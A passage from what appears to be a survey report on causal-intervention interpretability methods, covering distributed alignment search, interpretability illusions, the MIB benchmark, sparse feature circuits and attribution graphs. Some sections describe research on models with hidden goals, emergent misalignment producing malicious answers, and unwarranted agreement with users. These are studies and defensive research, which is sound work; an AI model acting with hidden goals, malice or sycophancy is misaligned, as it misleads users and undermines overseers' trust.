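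The second test used BERT on sentence pairs like those in the group's 2020 study, where the answer depends on whether one word implies another and whether the sentences contain "not". DAS again reached 100%, in layer 9, compared with 51% for the closest match to individual neurons. Unlike in the first test, the second rotation split the directions for "the first word implies the second" into the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of 97% to 98%. At that point BERT was representing both words but had not yet computed the relation between them. A perfect score for a variable can therefore mean that the network stores only the information needed to compute it.

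The scores also somewhat overstate the method's performance, because each is the best of three training runs, measured on the same pairs used for training. The comparison with a search over neurons is unusable for BERT, because all nine of the search's scores are identical to those for the equality networks, which looks like a copying error.

### Alpaca and the price of an item

Basic DAS requires the researcher to choose how many dimensions a variable occupies, and trying every number is impractical in a large model. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which adds a boundary that moves during training. The boundary separates the rotated coordinates that the swap takes from the source run from those it leaves unchanged. It is blurred at first, so coordinates near it mix values from both runs, and it sharpens as training continues.

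Researchers applied distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter, instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA. The task was to say "yes" if a price lay between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and "no" otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms and used random rotations to measure the score each could get without any training.

| What the algorithm stores | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
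|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | About 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | About 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | About 60% |
| The two limits as one interval | 72% | About 60% |

Alpaca apparently checks the price against each limit. It completed the checks by about layer 10, at a token position shortly after the price, and later copied the results to the last token. Each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the available dimensions. On 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong, the two-check algorithm still predicted the result of 71% of swaps, so the model seems to follow the same procedure even when its answer is wrong.

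The more persuasive evidence comes from testing a trained rotation on new prompts. The team trained a rotation with limits of $5.49 and $8.49, and it scored 94% with those limits and 95% with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Scores fell to 83% when the team added irrelevant sentences to the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

On a LLaMA model with random weights, DAS reached up to 69% on its training task, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. It could even find directions that made the random model output "dog" and "give". The score fell to 0% on every test with new material. DAS can evidently exploit accidental structure in a large network, and a good score on the training task doesn't rule this out.

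### What the general theory unifies

The same group developed a mathematical account of what these experiments test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if two procedures always end in the same place. A researcher can intervene on the network and then translate its state into the algorithm's terms, or translate first and then make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm:

translate(network after intervention) = algorithm after translated intervention

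*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger and colleagues, *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) extended this idea from interventions that replace a network's internal rule to interventions that transform it. The swap in the two-neuron example transforms the rule, because the layer's new activation still depends partly on the base run and is not fixed at a given value. Activation steering also transforms it, because a researcher adds a vector to whatever the model has computed.

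With this extension, the theory covers nearly every method in this report: activation and path patching, causal mediation analysis, causal tracing, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and DAS. It also covers steering, sparse autoencoders, and methods that erase a concept from a model's activations or learn which units to intervene on.

Causal abstraction gives researchers a common language for stating what an explanation means and how inaccurate it is. The theory covers almost any intervention, so a laboratory's experiments can fit it even if the laboratory hasn't adopted it. For example, a team that patches an attention head without proposing an algorithm has not used the theory, even though the theory describes the experiment.

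### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Because DAS searches for any direction that changes the output in the desired way, it may find one that the model does not use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). A direction passes the test if the activation along it differs between the two inputs and can influence the output. A direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated ones, one where the activation varies with the input without affecting the output, and another where it could affect the output but is the same for every input.

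Their toy network copies its input x into two of three hidden units and leaves the middle one at zero:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third unit carries the input's value to the output. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero for every input. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Because the disconnected unit differs between the two inputs, the patch makes the dormant unit nonzero. This has the same effect on the output as replacing the third unit, even though the third unit doesn't change.

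Transformer MLP layers have ample room for this. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions, three quarters of the total, have no effect on later parts of the model.

The researchers looked for the effect in the indirect-object task, where the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name. They used DAS to search for a direction that carried this position, both in an MLP outside the manually identified circuit and in the residual stream after the same layer. In the table, a reduction of 100% means that the average logit difference fell to zero, and a larger reduction means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

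| What the patch replaced | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

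The MLP as a whole did not move the position signal, but patching one direction inside it reduced the logit difference by nearly half. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. The direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect in the same test. Makelov and his co-authors therefore considered that it truly carried the position signal, and argued that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. Their check needs only the model's weights and one more patch.

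The argument also helps explain why, as Hase and colleagues found, ROME can edit a fact at layers where causal tracing shows little sign of it. Makelov and colleagues found that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a ROME-style edit of the weights. Such an edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

### The reply from Stanford

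In January 2024, the developers of DAS responded with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the technical definition, so the proposed test can reject explanations that Makelov's team would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the team had trained and evaluated its directions, but credited the examples with moving the field forward.

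The toy network supports their objection about the definition. If a researcher describes its hidden layer with rotated axes, (1, 1, 0)/√2 can become the axis that carries the signal, and the third unit becomes a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. The two descriptions are equally valid mathematically. Makelov and colleagues concede this in a footnote, where they say that they call one direction faithful and the other illusory only for exposition.

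The case for calling the direction illusory is stronger in a real transformer, because an equivalent change of axes would have to mix the activations of an MLP with those of the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. Alternatively, the MLP may really contain two position signals that normally cancel, which the patch separates. Makelov's team thought this unlikely, because almost every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

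The disagreement depends on what an explanation is for. The MLP direction works for someone who wants to control a model's output, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the model finds the answer by itself. The two sides still worked together, and the ICLR 2024 version of Makelov's paper lists Geiger as a co-author.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS uses rotations, which are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (July 2025) that without a restriction on the map, almost any algorithm fits almost any network.

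The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text. It also assumes that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input exactly and that, at every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must already solve the task. Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can run the algorithm in place of the network. It can identify the inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, and supply an activation that makes the network output that answer.

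The researchers, at ETH Zürich and EPFL, tested whether training can find such maps. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network and repeated the equality experiment. Scores with rotations fell sharply in the third layer, as in the Stanford study, but scores with the reversible network were close to perfect in every layer. The reversible network scored more than 80% even when the networks being analyzed had random weights.

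They obtained a starker result with the Pythia language models and the indirect-object task. The hypothesised algorithm stores only whether the two names appear in the same order in both halves of the sentence or in reverse. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, while those with 160 and 410 million did. Yet a flexible map fitted the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map achieved almost perfect scores at every stage, including before training. Scores for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

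Flexible probes have the same problem, and intervening on the network does not remove it if the researcher has trained the intervention.

The proof does not apply when the map is restricted to rotations, and rotations gave more sensible results in these experiments. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, and researchers have found some variables that are not stored this way. Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify their preference for rotations in the Pythia experiment. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned some of the task.

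A second restriction applies to the evidence for a map. When the researchers tested a flexible map on names that had not appeared in its training data, its score fell to a low level. The proof shows only that a perfect map exists, and that map may memorise every case and fail on new inputs. Random LLaMA had failed in the same way when Stanford changed the prompts. A DAS result is therefore much more credible if the rotation transfers to unfamiliar inputs and the same procedure fails on an untrained model.

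### A common benchmark

By 2025, researchers had many methods for finding circuits and causal variables but usually tested them on different tasks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with one track for circuits and one for causal variables. It has public leaderboards and a private test set. The benchmark tests methods on GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion).

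In the circuit track, each method ranks a model's connections and proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The benchmark patches everything outside each circuit and measures how much of the model's logit difference remains, which it calls faithfulness. One of its two scores is the average distance between faithfulness and the perfect value of 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. A method whose circuits always recovered half of the behaviour would score 0.5.

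| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen | Colour questions, Llama | Hard science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | Not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution patching with gradients averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

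The version with averaged gradients, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, did best on average across both scores and all tasks, though the simpler estimate beat it on multiple-choice questions with Llama. Patching every connection separately did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow. It also measures each connection alone, so it may fail to predict what happens when many are removed together. The faster method is often also the better one, which helps laboratories with large models.

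The other track is the natural test for DAS. One task tests whether a model answering a multiple-choice question first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter, a question Google DeepMind had studied in Chinchilla. For example, the base question might label its options A to D, while the source question labels them P to S and has its right answer in second place. Copying the position from the source run into the base run should produce B, and copying the letter should produce Q. A method has to find directions that carry only the position or only the letter.

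Another task is addition, where 17 + 25 requires carrying a one but 30 + 47 does not. If a model stores the carry separately, replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the answer from 42 to 32. For Llama, the table lists the average accuracy over all layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Answer position, colour questions | Answer position, easy science questions | Carried one | A city's continent |
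|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

DAS scored highest on these averages. Features from sparse autoencoders, which can be found without first stating an algorithm, generally did no better than ordinary neurons. None of the methods gave strong evidence that the models represent the carried one in addition, and the results for Gemma were at chance. The models may add numbers in some other way, or they may store the carry in a form that no rotation can isolate.

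The comparison favours DAS because DAS constructs its directions to maximise the score that the benchmark reports, whereas the sparse autoencoder method can only choose among existing features. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as a high mark for unsupervised methods to aim for. The leading methods in both tracks also come from people who helped build the benchmark, Hanna and Belinkov in one track and Geiger in the other. Outsiders can challenge those results through the private test set and open leaderboard.

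The BlackboxNLP workshop used the MIB benchmark for a competition later that year. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components substantially improved results on causal variables. On circuits, combining several methods and filtering out connections with unstable effects helped most. The July paper makes higher scores from non-linear methods hard to interpret, because models may store some variables along curves, or the maps may have begun to solve the tasks themselves. Testing on unseen data helps distinguish these explanations, but MIB does not ask entrants to run their maps on an untrained model.

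### Who uses DAS

The DAS experiments described here come from universities and independent groups. None of MIB's 23 authors lists Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an employer, although an OpenAI grant programme supported one author and a Google gift supported another. Geiger has since worked at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, which brings expertise in causal abstraction into industry. However, a startup's research does not raise any laboratory's grade.

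Google DeepMind comes closest to having used DAS, through Nanda. He had joined the company by the time he and two researchers from the SERI MATS training programme ran DAS on GPT-2 Small, but their paper gives no affiliation for him. Like his attribution patching post, the paper falls just short of counting as "tried once" for a laboratory. The Chinchilla study also replaced attention heads' queries and keys with three-dimensional versions, which Makelov and colleagues class as a close relative of patching along directions, but it did not train those dimensions to match an algorithm. These papers contain no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI ever ran DAS.

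The most likely reason is that DAS can only test an algorithm that somebody has already written down. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they were limited to the causal models they thought of, and their task only required comparing three prices. A laboratory examining a new model often wants to find behaviour that nobody has predicted, and nobody has a candidate algorithm for most of what a chatbot does. Causal scrubbing fits this explanation, since it also requires a stated hypothesis and has no publicly known use at AI laboratories.

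A lack of specific hypotheses can't be the whole reason, because laboratories sometimes have them. Lieberum's team suspected that Chinchilla stored an answer's position in the list of multiple-choice options, and DAS was already public when they reported this. MIB later used DAS to test much the same idea on open models, with good results.

Computing requirements are less of an obstacle to companies using DAS. For Alpaca, the rotation matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, and a model with vectors four times as long would need 268 million for each location searched. That is a burden for a university but a small one for a company that trains far larger networks. A search for a single direction, like Makelov's, needs only one number per neuron. Software is not the obstacle either, since the Stanford group released its library, pyvene, with a DAS tutorial.

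Doubts about reliability may have discouraged some researchers from using DAS, as the dormant-pathway paper appeared only eight months after it. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both built research on sparse autoencoder features, which did worse than DAS on MIB. These features are not guaranteed to match the variables researchers have in mind, but they give researchers something to look at before they have a hypothesis to test.

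## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use causal interventions with learned features, 2024–2026

A patch can show that an attention head matters to an answer without showing what the head contributed, because one head usually takes part in many unrelated computations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) isolates a single variable, but only one that a researcher has already named. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features offered a way to avoid both problems, because researchers don't have to name them in advance and can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. In March 2024, a mostly academic team used gradients to estimate the effects of patching features instead of heads. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published related methods.

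### Patching a single feature

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues studied Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters. Several members of the team had helped develop the older methods, including David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, who worked on causal tracing, and Rager, who worked on edge attribution patching. Aaron Mueller, another member, later led the work on the MIB benchmark. Marks, Bau and Mueller were at Northeastern University.

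A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum:

activation = (strength × direction, added up over all features) + constant + error

Most features have a strength of zero on any given input. The error is the part of the vector that the features fail to reproduce, and in Pythia-70M it accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance. Suppose the vector after "The teachers" is 4 × "plural noun" + 2 × "school" + error, and the vector after "The teacher" is 0 × "plural noun" + 2.5 × "school" + a different error. An ordinary patch copies the whole second vector into the first run, which changes all three terms. If a patch changes only the strength of "plural noun", from 4 to 0, any effect on the verb comes from that feature.

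The team trained autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions. The team then found a circuit in four steps.

1. Run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and save every feature's strength and every error. The metric is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".
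2. Use gradients to estimate how the metric would change if each feature took its value from the other prompt. Do the same for the errors.
3. Keep the features and errors whose estimated effects exceed a threshold.
4. Estimate the effects of the connections between them and keep the large ones.

Plain attribution patching gave accurate estimates for most features but underestimated the effects of those in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where Nanda had also found it inaccurate in GPT-2 Small. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations. Their version blends activations inside the model, while Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov had blended the input embeddings of the two prompts. It needs separate runs for each layer because a blend at one layer changes everything after it, but the model was small enough to make this practical.

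The test task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". To measure faithfulness, the researchers set everything outside a circuit to its average value and calculated how much of the model's performance survived:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated)

Fewer than 100 features and errors accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. These counts exaggerate the advantage of features, because each error counts as one item but is an entire vector that nobody can interpret. When the team removed the residual stream's errors from the circuits, performance dropped severely. The team measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier features respond to particular words, which may not appear in the test sentences.

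A circuit small enough for a person to read explained much less. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the researchers raised the threshold until 86 items remained, and faithfulness fell to 0.21. This smaller circuit still showed a plausible mechanism. One group of features detects whether the main subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. Others detect the end of the clause "that the managers like" and carry that information there.

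### Removing a cue that nobody labelled

Buck Shlegeris had argued that researchers should show that interpretability methods are useful on practical tasks. Marks and colleagues thanked him and others for discussing ideas that led to such an experiment. They trained a classifier on the biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in this data, so the labels didn't indicate which of the two the classifier should learn.

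Their method for repairing the classifier, called SHIFT, first finds the circuit behind its answers. Because there was no second prompt to copy activations from, the researchers estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. They read through the circuit's 67 features and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to a person's profession, many of which responded to language associated with women. The table gives results on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Agreement with gender should be near 50% if the classifier ignores gender.

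| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Without them, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without 55 neurons chosen using the balanced set | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced set from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

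SHIFT performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced data. The neuron version did worse, even though it used the balanced labels to select which neurons to remove. The researchers had to abandon a fairer comparison, in which people would have judged the neurons, because almost none of the neurons were interpretable.

This result may be compatible with MIB's finding that features did no better than neurons at isolating a chosen variable, despite the apparent conflict. MIB measures how precisely a direction carries the variable, while SHIFT requires features that a person can recognise, and a person may recognise a feature that doesn't exactly match any variable.

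The team also automated the search by using a clustering algorithm to sort the model's predictions into thousands of groups and producing a circuit for each. In one group, the model continued a sequence such as "A3 … A" with 4. Some features in that circuit copied the 3 from earlier in the text, and another advanced it to the next number. Marks and colleagues described evaluating these circuits as an open problem.

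Marks later moved to Anthropic. By March 2025, the company's interpretability team was studying a model with hidden goals, based on an earlier model that he and Johannes Treutlein had developed.

### Connections that add up

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* appeared that month. In it, Ameisen and colleagues objected that patching doesn't give connections an interpretable strength. They meant a linear strength, where the contributions of separate connections add up exactly to a component's activity. Patching effects often don't add up, for example when one attention head can compensate for another.

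Anthropic's method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one answer on one prompt. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs. The strength of each connection is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two features, and the later feature's input is the sum of its incoming strengths. For example, if three earlier features have activations of 4, 3 and 2 and weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3, the connections have strengths of 2.0, 0.6 and −0.6, and the later feature's input is 2.0.

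This is close to attribution patching. The weight is a gradient, so each strength is an activation multiplied by a gradient, as in the version of attribution patching that estimates the effect of setting an activation to zero. But Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed and route every MLP's contribution through the transcoder's features. This makes the relation between two directly connected features linear, so the gradient gives an exact answer. The answer is exact only for this simplified model, so errors can come from the simplification rather than from the gradient. Ameisen and colleagues credit the core logic for building the graphs to a 2024 paper by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda, who by then was at Google DeepMind.

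Anthropic trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers replaced the research model's MLPs with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. To study a single prompt, they added back the transcoder's errors as constants, so that the simplified model reproduced the original output exactly. Because the outputs would match even if the two models worked quite differently inside, the researchers tested each graph by intervening on the original model.

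### Suppressing groups of features

Their usual intervention has four steps and acts on a group of features that have similar roles on a given prompt, such as three that respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts.

1. Run the original model and save its MLP outputs, attention patterns and feature activations.
2. Change the chosen features, typically by multiplying their activations by −1, and work out how the MLP outputs would change over a range of layers.
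3. Run the model with those changed MLP outputs fixed in place. Let the later MLPs respond, but keep the attention patterns as they were.
4. Check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Anthropic calls this constrained patching, but the new value is usually a multiple of the old one rather than a value from another prompt. Most of these experiments are steering or ablation by the definitions in earlier sections.

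The research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote that word's initial in the correct position. When the researchers suppressed the features for one word, the features that promote its initial weakened. The features that promote "DA" weakened when the researchers suppressed the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics".

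Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one route that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. When researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the estimate stayed mostly intact but the answer changed from 95 to 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91, and the researchers warned against reading too much into the numbers.

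Several choices make these tests easier to pass than they appear. With attention fixed, changing one feature will almost certainly affect the features directly connected to it, because the calculation uses the same fixed weights, so the informative effects are those further along the chain. The researchers also tried several ranges of layers and generally reported the one with the largest effect. They chose the strength of each intervention by experiment, and setting a feature to zero was often too weak to change the answer. The single feature that promotes "A" as the second letter of the acronym had little effect when they multiplied it by −1 and a clear effect when they multiplied it by −5.

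More systematic checks gave mixed results. The researchers removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were fairly good at showing which features influence which others. The researchers also made the same changes to the simplified and original models and compared the effects inside each. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. As the effects passed through more layers, their predicted direction gradually became less accurate and their predicted size could become badly wrong.

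A graph shows a feature's effects more reliably a few layers away than at the far end of the model. The cross-layer design shortens the paths through the graph because one feature can write to many layers. For an analogy about capital cities, paths averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. But a short path can leave out steps that the original model takes. On a similar prompt, the layer-by-layer version showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph could not show.

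### What the graphs leave out

Because the method fixes attention patterns, it can show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to that information. For some prompts, the reason is the most important part. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", induction heads lead the model to continue with "Sally", but the attribution graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. Ameisen and colleagues accept that this could be considered a step backwards, since older methods had explained the induction behavior.

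The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "(B) 1945" to a question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to features for the letter B but didn't show how the model identified B as the correct option. Interventions pointed to three features that seem to mark the correct option, but the rest of the explanation was conjecture. Two years earlier, Google DeepMind had used path patching to study almost the same research question in Chinchilla. Path patching can follow information into an attention pattern, but it describes that information in terms of heads with many functions.

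The graphs also show only active features, even though a feature's absence can explain an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress features that represent being unable to answer. To find the suppressed features, Anthropic's researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin and focused on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. They expected these contrasting pairs to be important in much future work. The pairs serve much the same purpose as the clean and corrupted prompts in activation patching.

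Unlike Chinchilla, Claude 3.5 Haiku was available to the public. A companion paper used attribution graphs to study nine of its behaviours, including planning, refusals and hallucinations. Because this work is research rather than an audit or safety report, it falls just short of the highest grade on its own. It also counts as use of a relative of attribution patching, since neither activation patching nor path patching was the main tool.

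### Which features cause a misaligned answer

OpenAI's clearest use of attribution patching came from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice about a narrow subject starts giving malicious answers on unrelated ones. The company's researchers at first looked for the cause by comparing activations. They used a sparse autoencoder with about 2 million features, trained on a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, to measure which features became more or less active after fine-tuning. They then tested the leading candidates by steering the model with each feature's direction and observing the answers.

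OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, applied this approach to the 1,000 features that had weakened the most. The feature that weakened most is normally strongest at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it brought every misaligned model's misalignment score below 1% without making the answers incoherent. But suppressing many of the features that best restored alignment did little to make the original model misaligned. Denoising and noising disagree in the same way in an OR arrangement, where either component alone is enough to produce the behavior.

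Comparing activations can mislead, because the feature that changed most may not have caused the behaviour. It also requires a second, well-behaved version of the model. Testing every feature by steering would avoid the first problem but take too much computation, because each test involves generating and grading many answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used gradients to choose which features to steer.

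They begin with a prompt to which the misaligned model sometimes gives a bad answer and sometimes an acceptable one. The question for each feature is how much less likely the bad answer would be if the feature had its average value. Setting a feature to its average is mean ablation, and doing it exactly would take a separate forward pass for each of the 2 million features. The estimate for one feature at one token of the prompt is:

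attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − average a) · d)

Here a is the activation vector, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss, a penalty that rises as the answer becomes less likely. In an invented example, the activation along the feature's direction is 3, its average over a wide range of prompts is 1, and the gradient for the bad answer is −0.25. The attribution is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so ablating the feature would raise the loss by about 0.5 and make the bad answer less likely. If the gradient for the acceptable answer is 0.05, its attribution is −0.05 × 2 = −0.1. The researchers subtract the second attribution from the first, which gives 0.6, and average the result over tokens and pairs of answers.

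Activation patching compares two prompts to find which activations account for the different answers. This method uses the same prompt for both answers, so the activations being scored are identical and the two scores differ only because of the gradients. Researchers don't have to write a corrupted prompt, which would be difficult for a trait as broad as malice. However, the replacement value is an average, so the method has the usual drawbacks of mean ablation.

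### Two case studies and a steering check

In the first case study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers and kept the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution. Many of these features were close to words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". The second study used 148 pairs of answers and a different model, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

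They compared each set of 100 features chosen by attribution with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a well-behaved one. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model and strengthened it in the well-behaved model. In the emergent-misalignment study, GPT-5 graded the answers. In both case studies, the attribution set contained more features that could change the behaviour, and its features had a larger effect on average.

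The same feature ranked first by attribution in both studies. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and unwarranted agreement by 40%, more than strengthening any other feature tested. It is most active on heated political writing, and the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. They had not expected such different problems to share a cause.

Steering is a weaker check on the attribution scores than it seems, because it shows that a feature can produce the behaviour, while the scores are meant to show whether it did so in the answers under study. The researchers make this distinction when they explain why they did not rank features by gradient alone. They could have checked the scores more directly by ablating the highest-scoring features on the original prompts and measuring how far the probability of each answer fell, but they report no such comparison. They do note that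 the attribution estimate is poor on the flat part of a sigmoid and that averaging gradients would help.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe their formula as the standard one and credit it to Nanda, to Marks's team, and to the edge attribution patching paper by Syed, Rager and Conmy. An idea that Nanda had begun to explore inside Anthropic thus reached OpenAI through his public post, a workshop paper and university-led research. Based on this study, this report grades OpenAI's use of attribution patching as "tried once". OpenAI's researchers tested models that they had obtained or altered to study bad behaviour, so the study is not evidence that OpenAI routinely checks ChatGPT with this method.

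### Ablation tests on sparse models at OpenAI

A month earlier, another OpenAI team had tried to find circuits without using learned dictionaries of features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections is less able to mix unrelated concepts, so the team could use the model's own neurons and channels as the parts of a circuit.

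They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the circuit, the smallest set of parts that kept the loss at 0.15, or a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer. It removed a part by fixing it at its average over the training text. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models of similar quality. When the team removed only the circuit and left the rest of the model in place, performance fell sharply, which showed that the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

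Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and used activation patching to check their descriptions of the parts. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal, which selects the matching closing mark.

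Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 20 tokens give 0.1, the same as one in 10. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as a simple one, and it did. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite error. Long nested lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

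As a step towards explaining ordinary models directly, the team trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that convert its activations into those of an ordinary four-layer model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to produce a single mark after a double one. A similar intervention on a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

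These experiments are better evidence that OpenAI uses activation patching than its Transformer Debugger was, because OpenAI applied the method to models it had trained. They still rate no higher than "tried once", since patching was a supporting check in a single paper. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. OpenAI's grade for causal scrubbing is therefore "cited", the same as Google DeepMind's.

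Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary models, and the researchers do not expect the approach to explain a leading model in full. They suggest using it to study narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

### Google DeepMind's researchers and open models

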